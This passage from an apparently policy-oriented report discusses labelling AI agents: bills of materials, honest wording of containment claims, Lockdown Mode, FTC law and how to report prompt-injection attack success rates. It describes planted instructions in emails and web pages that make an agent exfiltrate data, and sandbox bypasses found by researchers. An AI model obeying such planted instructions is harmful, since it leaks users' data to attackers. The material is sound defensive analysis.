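Many agents connect to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that an MCP server is more than an installed package, because its tool descriptions directly affect what the agent plans and does. If the operator of a remote server rewrites these descriptions, the seller's SBOM stays the same.

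Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes listing every skill with its version, a hash of its contents, its declared permissions and its known flaws. The list is compatible with CycloneDX, so companies could load it into vulnerability software they already use. However, the skill's author declares the permissions, and a malicious author would presumably leave most of them out.

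The components can also change after the seller has made the list. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds an agent's bill of materials by analysing its source code. This analysis can show, for example, which tools each agent may call. But *AgentFlow* notes that agents can discover and install third-party components while they run. An inventory based on source code would probably miss those.

### Proposals for AI bills of materials

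In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The set has fifty fields in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

The model fields include the version, producer, hash and date of the last update. Another field describes how data flows through the system, including to outside services and between agents. There is no field for the system prompt. The group considered adding a field for the system's autonomy but decided against it, noting that countries may address autonomy differently.

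The list suits the maker of a model better than the buyer of an agent. Twenty-three of the fifty fields describe models and datasets, and a seller that rents its model from another company could not fill in many of them. A single field covers all of the security controls and mentions prompt injection controls only as an example. A seller could write "multi-layered guardrails" there, and a label should not accept an entry that vague.

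*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the G7 document is likely to change as AI develops. CISA added no AI fields to its own July revision and referred readers to the G7 list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that groups within OWASP are exploring open-source tools for AI bills of materials.

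*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) comes closer to what a label for agents needs. It leaves software packages to the SBOM and training history to the AI bill of materials, and adds a separate record of the agent's tools, reachable data, approvals, credentials and memory. Most of this information is already on the panel, so a seller could produce both from the same data. A company could also compare the records for two releases and notice that the newer release can make payments.

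### Tracing one flaw through the example assistant

Here is a short component list for the consultant's assistant. The consultant added the last two items after buying it.

| Component | Version | Supplier | Where it runs | In an ordinary SBOM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 4.2 | Seller | Laptop | Yes |
| Invoice reader | 2.3 | Another company | Laptop, outside the container | Yes |
| PDF library inside the invoice reader | 1.8 | Open-source project | Laptop, outside the container | Only if the list goes below the top level |
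| Model | 14 November 2026 | Seller | Seller's servers | Usually not |
| System prompt | Changed 1 December 2026 | Seller | Sent with each request | No |
| Train timetable server | Not stated | Another company | That company's servers | No |
| Expense report skill | 1.1 | Unknown author | Laptop | No |

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made PDF can cause versions 2.0 to 2.3 of the invoice reader to run commands chosen by whoever made the PDF. The invoice reader's maker discloses the flaw and fixes it in version 2.4.

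The assistant's seller searches its SBOMs and finds reader 2.3 in versions 4.0 to 4.2 of the assistant. It then checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The assistant opens attachments when it summarises email, and anyone can email the consultant. The reader also runs outside the container, so the attacker's commands could open the consultant's tax returns, which the container protects from programs the model writes. The seller publishes an advisory that marks all three versions as affected, then releases version 4.3 with the repaired reader and marks it as fixed. A rival that uses the same reader only to create invoices, never to open them, might correctly report "not affected".

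If the flaw were in the PDF library instead, the seller would not find it by searching a list that meets only the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum, because that list would include the invoice reader but not the library inside it. The seller would learn of the problem only if the invoice reader's maker noticed it and passed on a warning.

If the flaw is in the timetable server, even the most thorough list from the seller won't help, because the consultant connected that server. Only the scaffold on the laptop has a record of the connection. The scaffold should therefore be able to produce a current list of everything attached to it, which the seller could use to warn the user.

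### How accurate SBOMs are

Recent studies give little support to two optimistic ideas CISA has about SBOM quality. CISA says in the revision that the technology has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data. It also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 public code repositories, then did so again a year later with updated tools, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all. In the first round, pairs of tools agreed on average on only 7.84% of packages in C and C++ projects, 10.09% in Python and 12.77% in Java. Agreement had not improved a year later. On average, the old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only about half the packages.

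Tools can agree and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also tested them on Python projects whose dependencies they had established separately. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages but produced only 36 usable lists, while the others produced 84 to 100. Four of the others found between 12% and 43% of the packages, and the sixth found none. No tool identified more than a fifth of the licences correctly. The poor results were partly due to the projects themselves, since about three quarters of the packages they used had no stated version.

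Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an SBOM should list. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three common tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, comparing each SBOM with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package installed.

| Tool | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
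| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

Syft and Trivy scored badly on JavaScript mainly because they left out development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to build and test software but do not ship. That may be right for a customer who only wants to know what is in the finished product. But Syft left them out of a project that used one package manager and included them in projects that used two others, which is hard to defend. None of the tools filled in the supplier field. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs.

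*Beyond Compliance* (2026), a large study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, found that inexact versions also force vulnerability scanners either to report too many flaws or to ignore affected components.

Many SBOMs also fail to record which components depend on which. In *No Edges, No Verdict*, Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026) examined 78,612 SBOMs that developers had stored in public code. Of the 77,092 readable files, 52.9% left out these dependency relationships. One automated project had produced nearly half the files, and without them the share was 42.3%. If a scanner finds no path from a product to a faulty component, it may treat the component as unreachable and set the flaw aside. In a small test with 18 SBOMs, this reasoning suppressed 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. The sample is too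 small to give a general rate, but it shows that missing dependency data can make a product look safer than it is.

A careful seller could probably do better than most of these results suggest, because the researchers mostly ran general-purpose tools on other people's code or collected old files, while a seller can record exactly what goes into its own product as it builds it. But attackers could alter an SBOM's contents by exploiting differences in how tools read files, according to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research. On a label, a component's absence from the list should therefore not count as proof that the product doesn't contain it.

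### The US federal position

US government agencies once had to obtain a signed security self-attestation from the supplier, on a standard form, before using certain third-party software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The White House budget office (OMB) ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Vought called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

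Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may require a current SBOM on request, but neither is now a general requirement. Individual programmes can require more. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), which predates the change, advised companies interested in the Golden Dome missile-defence programme to prepare detailed lists covering their whole supply chain. CISA's July revision sets expectations for SBOMs but doesn't require anyone to supply one, so it doesn't reverse the policy.

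Under the January memo, an agency that wants SBOMs from a cloud platform should ask for a list of what is running in production. This would also suit hosted agents, because such a list would match the product customers use more closely than one made from source code.

The complaint about burdensome paperwork deserves some weight in designing an agent label. The consultant learns very little from a signed form stating that a company follows good practices. A component list that can be used to match a newly discovered flaw to a particular version is more useful, but only if the seller keeps it accurate and somebody searches it.

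### Do published lists help attackers?

Sellers may object that a public SBOM helps attackers choose targets. Once the flaw in the invoice reader becomes known, anyone could easily search a public registry for products that contain version 2.3 and attack their users before the sellers release a fix.

The objection is weaker for software on the user's own computer. An attacker can buy the assistant and analyze it to identify many of its components. CISA suggests that customers use the same kind of analysis to find components missing from an SBOM. Attackers can also send the malicious PDF to thousands of people without knowing which software they use. But outsiders can't inspect components on the seller's servers, so a detailed public list of those could give an attacker information that is otherwise hard to get.

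A sensible compromise is to give the complete SBOM to customers and their security advisers but not to the general public. CISA accepts such access controls, provided they don't stop authorised parties from sharing the data with each other or loading it into trusted security tools. An attacker could get around the controls by paying for a month's subscription, so the controls would do more to slow a search across many products than to protect any one product. Whatever a seller does with the list, it should publish whether a serious flaw affects its product as soon as users can protect themselves.

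### What to put on the label

Most of this information should stay off the panel. Few shoppers would choose an assistant because of its PDF library, and fifty fields would bury the entries that matter to them. The following division would give each reader what they can use:

| Information | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Product version; model name, version or date, and supplier | Heading of the panel |
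| Whether users can add outside tools or skills | Panel, in the access entry |
| Built-in tools, outside services and skills; date of the last system prompt change; status of known flaws | Technical sheet, one click away |
| Complete SBOM | Customers, through a link on the sheet |
| Text of the system prompt | Outside testers and regulators, on request |

The label's heading should name the model because some buyers avoid particular suppliers and reviewers need to know which model a test covered. An outsider usually can't confirm which version of a hosted model is running, so the label should mark this information as the seller's own statement.

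Sellers that rent a model may not know its version. Some suppliers let customers fix the version, while others may update a model under the same name. The label should therefore let sellers answer "Supplier may change the model without notice." Printing that would be awkward, which might prompt sellers to negotiate for a fixed version or at least advance warning of changes.

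## Describing containment without overclaiming

Overclaiming means stating or implying more protection than the design or the evidence supports. A seller can fill in the whole panel honestly and still overclaim by advertising that the product "runs in a secure sandbox". The phrase would be true of the consultant's assistant, but it would imply too much protection because the assistant can email invoices to anyone. More people will probably see a seller's slogans than its panel, so a label scheme needs rules for both.

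### What the phrase leaves open

A buyer who reads "Runs in a secure sandbox" cannot tell what is isolated, from whom, by what mechanism, under which settings, or with what exceptions.

Sellers differ widely in what they isolate. The assistant's container holds only the programs that the model writes, whereas ChatGPT Agent's browser and terminal run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The "natural sandbox" of HubSpot's agents may not be an isolated environment.

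The sandbox may also protect someone other than the buyer. A company that runs thousands of customers' agents on shared servers has to keep each customer's programs away from the others and from its own systems. The company could truthfully advertise this isolation to the consultant, but the isolation would do nothing about an instruction hidden in a recipe page.

Containment mechanisms differ in strength. A program may escape a container through a flaw in the operating system kernel it shares with the host, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel and leaves fewer ways out. Default settings also matter because the sandbox may be off until the user turns it on. The tools exempt from the sandbox often include those people buy an agent for, such as mail and the browser.

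### Why a sandbox on the laptop doesn't protect the mailbox

The consultant's messages are on the mail provider's servers. A sandbox controls which files and network addresses a program on the laptop can reach, but the provider controls access to the mailbox by checking a token. The assistant has a valid token, so a planted instruction can succeed without any program escaping the sandbox.

Moving the mail tool into the container wouldn't help much. The tool would still need to connect to the mail server, so the seller would have to add that server to the list of permitted addresses. A network rule can check that a message goes to the mail server, but the server then delivers the message to whoever it is addressed to.

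The limit has to be enforced where ordinary code can check the recipient, such as in the mail tool or on the mail server. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three ways to restrict an email agent: let it process only mail from trusted senders, narrow its access to the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. All three can protect the mailbox without a sandbox. The recipient rule is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a tester only has to ask the assistant to write to an unapproved address.

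### Limits in code and limits that depend on the model

What a seller can fairly claim depends on what enforces the limit.

| What enforces the limit | Example | Useful evidence | Strongest fair wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code or hardware | The mail server rejects unknown recipients | The rule itself, and a test that attempts forbidden actions | "Cannot" |
| A filter | A classifier scans web pages for planted instructions | The share it catches in a stated test | "Catches some" |
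| The model's training or instructions | The system prompt forbids emailing strangers | The attack success rate in a stated test | "Is less likely to" |
| The user's approval | The scaffold waits for a click | A test that it always waits, and data on how often users refuse | "Asks first" |

A tester can check a limit enforced in code by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden action. If the mail server rejects them all, a cleverer prompt injection won't change the result, because the rule doesn't depend on the model. The test can't rule out a flaw in the code or another route around it, so even a well-supported "cannot" means "cannot unless the code has a flaw or can be bypassed".

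Testing a model cannot justify a label that says an agent "cannot" do something. If the model ignores 500 planted instructions, the seller knows only how it responded to those 500, and an attacker can write a new one that might work. Testing a filter has the same limit, even if the filter runs outside the model, because it can fail to recognise an attack.

Some limits combine both kinds. When the example assistant asks before a purchase, the scaffold holds the purchase until it is approved, but the model has to recognise the purchase first. An attacker who misleads the model about the purchase avoids the approval step. A label should classify such a limit by its least dependable part.

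The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards. That guidance is for organisations that test agents in cyber security work, and it excludes agents in production. The warning still seems sound for products because customers' agents also read content that attackers have written.

Code can enforce more precise limits than blocking an address. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that converts the user's request into a program in a restricted language. An interpreter runs the program, tracking where each piece of data came from and checking security policies. The Forum calls the resulting guarantees deterministic, but they depend on how good the policies are. For example, the fixed plan that Hayum and colleagues describe fails if no rule checks the recipient's address.

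### A template for containment claims

A containment claim should have eight parts. The table defines each part and gives an example for the consultant's assistant, with separate entries for the laptop and the mailbox.

| Part | What the seller states | Files on the laptop | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the limit protects | Every file outside one project folder | All messages |
| Boundary | What the agent cannot do to it | Programs the model writes cannot read or change these files | None: the assistant reads everything and can write to anyone |
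| Attacker | Whom the limit is meant to stop | Anyone who plants instructions in an email or web page | No one |
| Configuration | Version and settings | Version 4.2, all settings | Version 4.2, all settings |
| Enforcement point | What applies the limit | Container on the laptop | No limit |
| Exceptions | What the limit does not cover | The invoice reader, the browser, the mail tool, and any tool or skill the user adds | Not applicable |
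| Evidence | Who tested it, and how | Seller's staff attacked the product in November 2026; no outside test | Same |
| Date | When the statement was last correct | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

The seller has to make a separate claim for each important asset. If it could make one claim for the whole product, it would make it about the laptop and leave out the mailbox.

The front of the panel needs a much shorter statement, which for this assistant could read: "Programs it writes cannot read your other files, but a hostile email or web page could make it send your messages to a stranger."

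The same template turns three common slogans into claims that a buyer could use. Each belongs to a different imaginary product.

| Slogan | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| "Runs in a secure sandbox" | Programs the agent writes run in a virtual machine on our servers. They cannot read files on your computer, even if a web page has hijacked the agent. This applies in every setting, but not to files you upload or accounts you connect. An outside firm tried to break out of version 3.1 in May 2026 and failed. |
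| "Protected against prompt injection" | By default, a filter scans web pages for instructions planted to make the agent send your files to a stranger. It misses some attacks and does not scan email attachments. Our own staff tested version 2.0 in October 2026; the results are on the technical sheet. |
| "Your data never leaves your device" | With "local model" on, a firewall rule stops the agent from sending your documents anywhere, even if a document contains planted instructions. Crash reports are an exception and may include file names. The setting is off when you install the product, and the agent then sends your documents to our model supplier. Our own staff tested version 5.4 in September 2026. |

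The last slogan was false for anyone who kept the default settings, and a seller who had to write out the configuration would have noticed. The second rewritten claim is the least impressive but probably the most useful to a buyer, because it shows that the protection is a filter and where that filter doesn't apply.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode is a useful example because OpenAI says it "deterministically" disables features, which is a claim about code rather than the model's behaviour.

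The mode aims to stop the last step of a data theft. An attacker who has planted an instruction still needs a way to get the data out, and a request for a web page can be enough, because the page's address can itself contain stolen text. ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode therefore reads only stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting's help page, lists the other restrictions:

- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary responses or retrieve them from the web.
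- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis, though it can work on files the user uploads.

The setting doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or Codex's network access. Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Users of personal accounts can also turn the setting off for a single chat.

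According to the launch announcement, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". In context, this refers to web browsing, but a hurried reader could easily apply it to the whole product. That would be a mistake, especially at a company whose administrators have connected ChatGPT to other services.

In such managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode, so it does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, and against letting a trusted app write or change anything if an attacker might see the result. For example, if an app can add comments to a document that an outsider can open, a planted instruction could make ChatGPT put confidential text in a comment, where the outsider could read it. OpenAI rates reading through trusted apps, and writing where only trusted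 people can see the result, as medium risks.

This is sensible advice, but administrators can ignore it. Two employees at different companies may both have Lockdown Mode on, one with no connected apps and the other with a dozen. So the name alone can't serve as a containment claim, and a label would have to list the apps that remain on.

OpenAI's wording for personal accounts has also changed. In June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, the mode blocked live access to connected services and all write actions through them, but allowed connections that used synced data. The current help page limits the block to cases where those actions "conflict with its security protections", so a user can't tell which actions remain possible. The change may reflect a more refined product, but a buyer can't check what the seller promised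 on the day of purchase without a dated record of earlier wording.

OpenAI is more candid than most sellers. It acknowledges on its help page that the mode does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and it lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Neither the help page nor the announcement includes test results.

### Two flaws and the claims they disproved

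Researchers at the security firm Check Point showed that one of those remaining risks was real. They bypassed Lockdown Mode through the feature that previews web pages written in a chat, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (2026). The preview had its own sandbox, which was supposed to ask for the user's approval before contacting anything outside. The researchers got content out of that sandbox and could then extract sensitive data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to a Korean news report, *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다* (송, 2026), and the details became public in early November.

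The flaw disproved the claim that previewed content could not communicate without approval, but it may not have disproved the sentence about OpenAI's network. The preview seems to run in the user's browser, so data could leave from there without any request leaving OpenAI's network. Because a promise about one route can stay true while data leaves by another, the template covers the asset as well as the boundary. The help page's list of restrictions also omits the preview feature, so a careful reader would have had no reason to worry about it.

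The other flaw was in the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer. Its sandbox was supposed to let the agent change files only in the folder where the user had started it, but an error in how the program set that boundary let the agent write elsewhere. OpenAI fixed the error in September 2025, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-59532.

The claim "Codex can change files only in your project folder" was therefore false for the affected versions, but "Programs run by Codex have no network access unless you allow it" remained true because the flaw did not affect the separate block on network connections. A user with these two specific claims could have worked out what was still safe, whereas "runs in a secure sandbox" would have been no help. The sandbox was ordinary code and looked independent of the model, but it could take its boundary from a value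 that the model had supplied.

Limits in code may still be better than trained behaviour, despite these two cases. OpenAI could repair both flaws with a software update, but no update has yet made a model immune to planted instructions.

### The law on deceptive security claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

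A seller also needs evidence for a claim before advertising it. The FTC treats an objective claim made without a "reasonable basis" as a violation in itself, even if the claim later turns out to be true. A seller that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the level of support it advertises. A seller that advertises a sandbox as "independently tested" therefore needs an independent test of the sandbox, and a general audit of the company would not be enough.

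The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, including the product's name and pictures. *Dietary Supplements*, an older FTC guide for advertisers, explains that a seller must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous advertisement. If a seller advertises that an email assistant "runs in a secure sandbox", many reasonable buyers would take it to mean that their email is safe, so the seller would have to be able to support that claim.

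Messieh (2024), in *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, counts 47 FTC cases against companies for unfair or deceptive security practices. A recent FTC case concerns Illusory Systems, which trades as Nomad and runs a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks. It advertised the service as "high security" and "security first", according to CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack*. In June 2022, after a security audit, it introduced code that it had not tested adequately. Hackers exploited a flaw in that code and took $186 million, of which customers permanently lost about $100 million.

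The FTC's proposed settlement, announced in December 2025, would bar Illusory from misrepresenting its security. It would also require the company to run a security programme, have an outsider assess the programme every two years, and return the money it recovered. The case suggests that even vague slogans can cause legal trouble when a company's practices are poor. But Illusory settled, so no court decided whether "security first" would have been deceptive by itself.

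Illuminate Education, an American school-software company, had claimed to protect students' data, but a hacker obtained the records of 10.1 million students. An FTC order finalised in June 2026 bars Illuminate from misrepresenting its security practices and requires it to delete data it doesn't need. The proposed order contained no financial penalty, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*. Inside Privacy's *FTC announces 10 year information security consent orders with Illuminate Education* reports that both orders last ten years rather than the usual twenty.

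The lack of a fine is fairly typical, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim. It can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of an existing order or of certain rules, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). A seller that overclaims once may therefore have to do little more than promise to stop.

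The FTC can also formally notify companies that it has found a practice unlawful, then seek penalties if they knowingly engage in it. The FTC (2023) sent about 670 such notices to sellers of health products over unsupported claims. Similar notices to agent sellers would make a first overclaim more expensive. The notices must be based on earlier litigated decisions, though, and sellers might dispute whether decisions about other products apply to sandboxes.

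Recent FTC cases on AI products mostly concern claims about performance and earnings. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. The most relevant is against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing. The FTC's order bars Workado from claiming that such a product works unless the company has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. An agent seller makes the same mistake if it tests resistance to instructions planted in web pages and then advertises the result as if it applied to email.

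In another of the three cases, the FTC banned Air AI from marketing business opportunities, after alleging that it had misled entrepreneurs about earnings and refunds. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) also finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. The FTC's case list includes Evolv Technologies, but its AI-powered scanners screen people for weapons, which is physical security. The FTC seems not to have brought a case about an agent's containment yet.

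The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims to consumers, including factually correct claims whose overall presentation is likely to deceive. It also bans omitting important information. Courts and authorities can require a seller to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the seller doesn't. When an infringement affects several countries and leads to coordinated enforcement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the seller's annual turnover in those countries.

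The consultant might not benefit, because the directive protects people who buy for private purposes. A separate directive on misleading advertising covers business customers and also lets authorities demand proof, but it doesn't set the same minimum for fines. Many assistants are sold to both private and business buyers, so an agent label should apply the same wording rules to both.

European authorities have started to apply consumer law to what AI companies fail to disclose. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The case was not about security, but a seller that advertises an agent's sandbox without mentioning the agent's access to the mailbox might face a similar complaint.

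### Rules for wording

General law works slowly and usually after someone has lost something. A label scheme can set stricter rules in advance and withdraw the label from a seller that breaks them. These rules would deal with most overclaiming about containment:

- "Secure", "safe", "isolated" and "sandboxed" may appear only with a named asset and attacker.
- "Cannot", "never" and "blocks" are for limits that ordinary code or hardware enforces.
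- "Guaranteed" and "unbreakable" are not allowed for any limit.
- "Designed to" and "helps prevent" do not count as claims.
- Every claim lists the accounts, tools and settings it does not cover. A seller that knows of no exceptions writes "none known" and the date.
- The most serious exception appears beside the claim, in the same size of type, without a click.

The rule on "designed to" exists because no test result could contradict a label that uses the phrase. A product that fails every test may still have been designed to pass. The rule may seem harsh, because careful companies like the phrase. OpenAI's help page, for example, describes Lockdown Mode as "designed to help prevent" the final stage of a data theft, which is reasonable in an explanation that goes on to list the gaps.

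If a scheme bans "secure sandbox", sellers will switch to another term, such as "vault". The list of banned terms should therefore illustrate a broader rule that every statement about protection must name the asset protected and the main exception. The rule should also cover product names and the seller's own advertisements. "Lockdown Mode" suggests that everything is shut, and people will remember the name much longer than the help page.

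### Will anyone read the qualifications?

One objection is that buyers remember "sandbox" and skip the rest. Press coverage of Lockdown Mode gives this some support. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, omits OpenAI's warning that data could still leave, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* includes it. Two articles are thin evidence, and neither shows what users understood.

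The objection is a good reason to keep the full template off the front of the panel, but a weaker reason to allow the unqualified slogan. If people will read only one sentence, that sentence should include the exception, as the assistant's short statement about files and messages does. The seller could not then cut the second half of the sentence, though a journalist still could.

Qualified claims are useful even when few buyers read them. A reviewer can test "programs cannot read files outside the project folder" in an afternoon. If the claim is false, a regulator can compare it with the product, and the seller can't reply that it meant something else, as it could if the label said only "secure".

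## Reporting resistance to attack in numbers

When a limit depends on the model's behaviour, a seller can only report how often attacks succeed. This attack success rate is a single percentage, but rates from different tests are hard to compare. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives rates without extra safeguards that range from 0.07% to 56.87% for that one model, mainly because the tests differ.

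### How a test is built

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a typical test. An agent reads an email that contains a hidden instruction to disclose sensitive information. The attack succeeds if the agent discloses the information, and fails if the agent only summarises the email as the user asked. Google's software then refines the email based on the agent's responses, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

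A tester could do the same to the consultant's assistant by planting the request for an invoice in one email, asking the assistant to summarize the inbox, and checking whether the invoice reached the outside address. The tester first has to choose the scenario, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts, whether the attacker can adapt, and which safeguards are on.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much these choices matter. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, supplied the attacks for every test in the table except the browser test. The brackets show the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

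| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards off | Extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks from public competitions | 1 | 0.1% | Not part of the test |
| Same benchmark | Same | 15 | 1.0% | Not part of the test |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Software that practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
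| Same coding scenarios | A stronger version with longer training | 200 | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Operating a desktop, 14 scenarios | Software trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |

The benchmark's figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts. The other percentages give the share of attempts that succeed. A label that gave only "attack success rate: 1%" could mean either.

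Attack success rates vary by scenario even within one benchmark. At 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a desktop, 0.3% in coding and never in the tests of other tools. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks in chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

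The tester must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a mail server rule stops the consultant's assistant from emailing unknown addresses. The rule doesn't change the attack success rate if the tester counts every time the model tries to send the invoice, but it lowers the rate to zero if the tester counts only invoices that arrive. Both figures are useful, but buyers mostly need the second.

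A stronger attacker raised the rate in the coding test from 9.26% to 56.87%, with the same model and scenarios. Anthropic considers these coding tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection with every attempt. That argument is reasonable for an agent that a company built for its own staff, but less reassuring for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy the consultant's assistant and practise on it before approaching any victim.

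Safeguards can also affect the result by changing which model answers. When a request looks like hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have been less dangerous. A seller that tested Fable 5.1 alone might have reported zero successful attacks, even though customers would have received answers mostly from Opus 4.8.

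### From one attempt to many

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Reducing the rate to 0.1% helps a good deal, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

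A reported failure rate of zero needs similar care, because the true rate may be higher. A product with a true rate of *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1%, and a product with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

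The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but this result alone cannot establish that.

### Why attempts are not independent

Two assistants can have the same attack success rate, averaged over all attempts, but expose a customer to different risks. For example, one assistant might have a 1% chance of obeying any hostile email, whoever receives it. Another might always obey hostile emails for the one customer in a hundred who has an unusual setting, and never for anyone else. Both have a 1% attack success rate, but a customer who receives 100 hostile emails has a 63% chance of a loss with the first assistant and a 1% chance with the second.

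Real products seem to fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic reports results by attempt and by scenario, so one can calculate how many scenarios would have failed if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. These are the results without extra safeguards:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Scenarios that would fail if attempts were independent | Scenarios that did fail |
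|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding (first attacker) | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5 with thinking, coding (first attacker) | 0.3% | About 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | About 26 of 110 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a desktop | 0.07% | About 2 of 14 | 2 |

In the first three rows, successes cluster in the weaker scenarios, and the formula predicts too many failures. The desktop test had only two successes, too few to reveal a pattern. An older result shows the same clustering. In February 2026, a single attack on Opus 4.6 operating a desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

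Adaptive attackers cause the opposite error. They learn from each failure, so *p* rises as they go and the formula predicts too few successes. They can also reuse wording that works on one copy of the assistant, since it will probably work on many others. The outcomes of sending the same email to a thousand users are therefore not independent.

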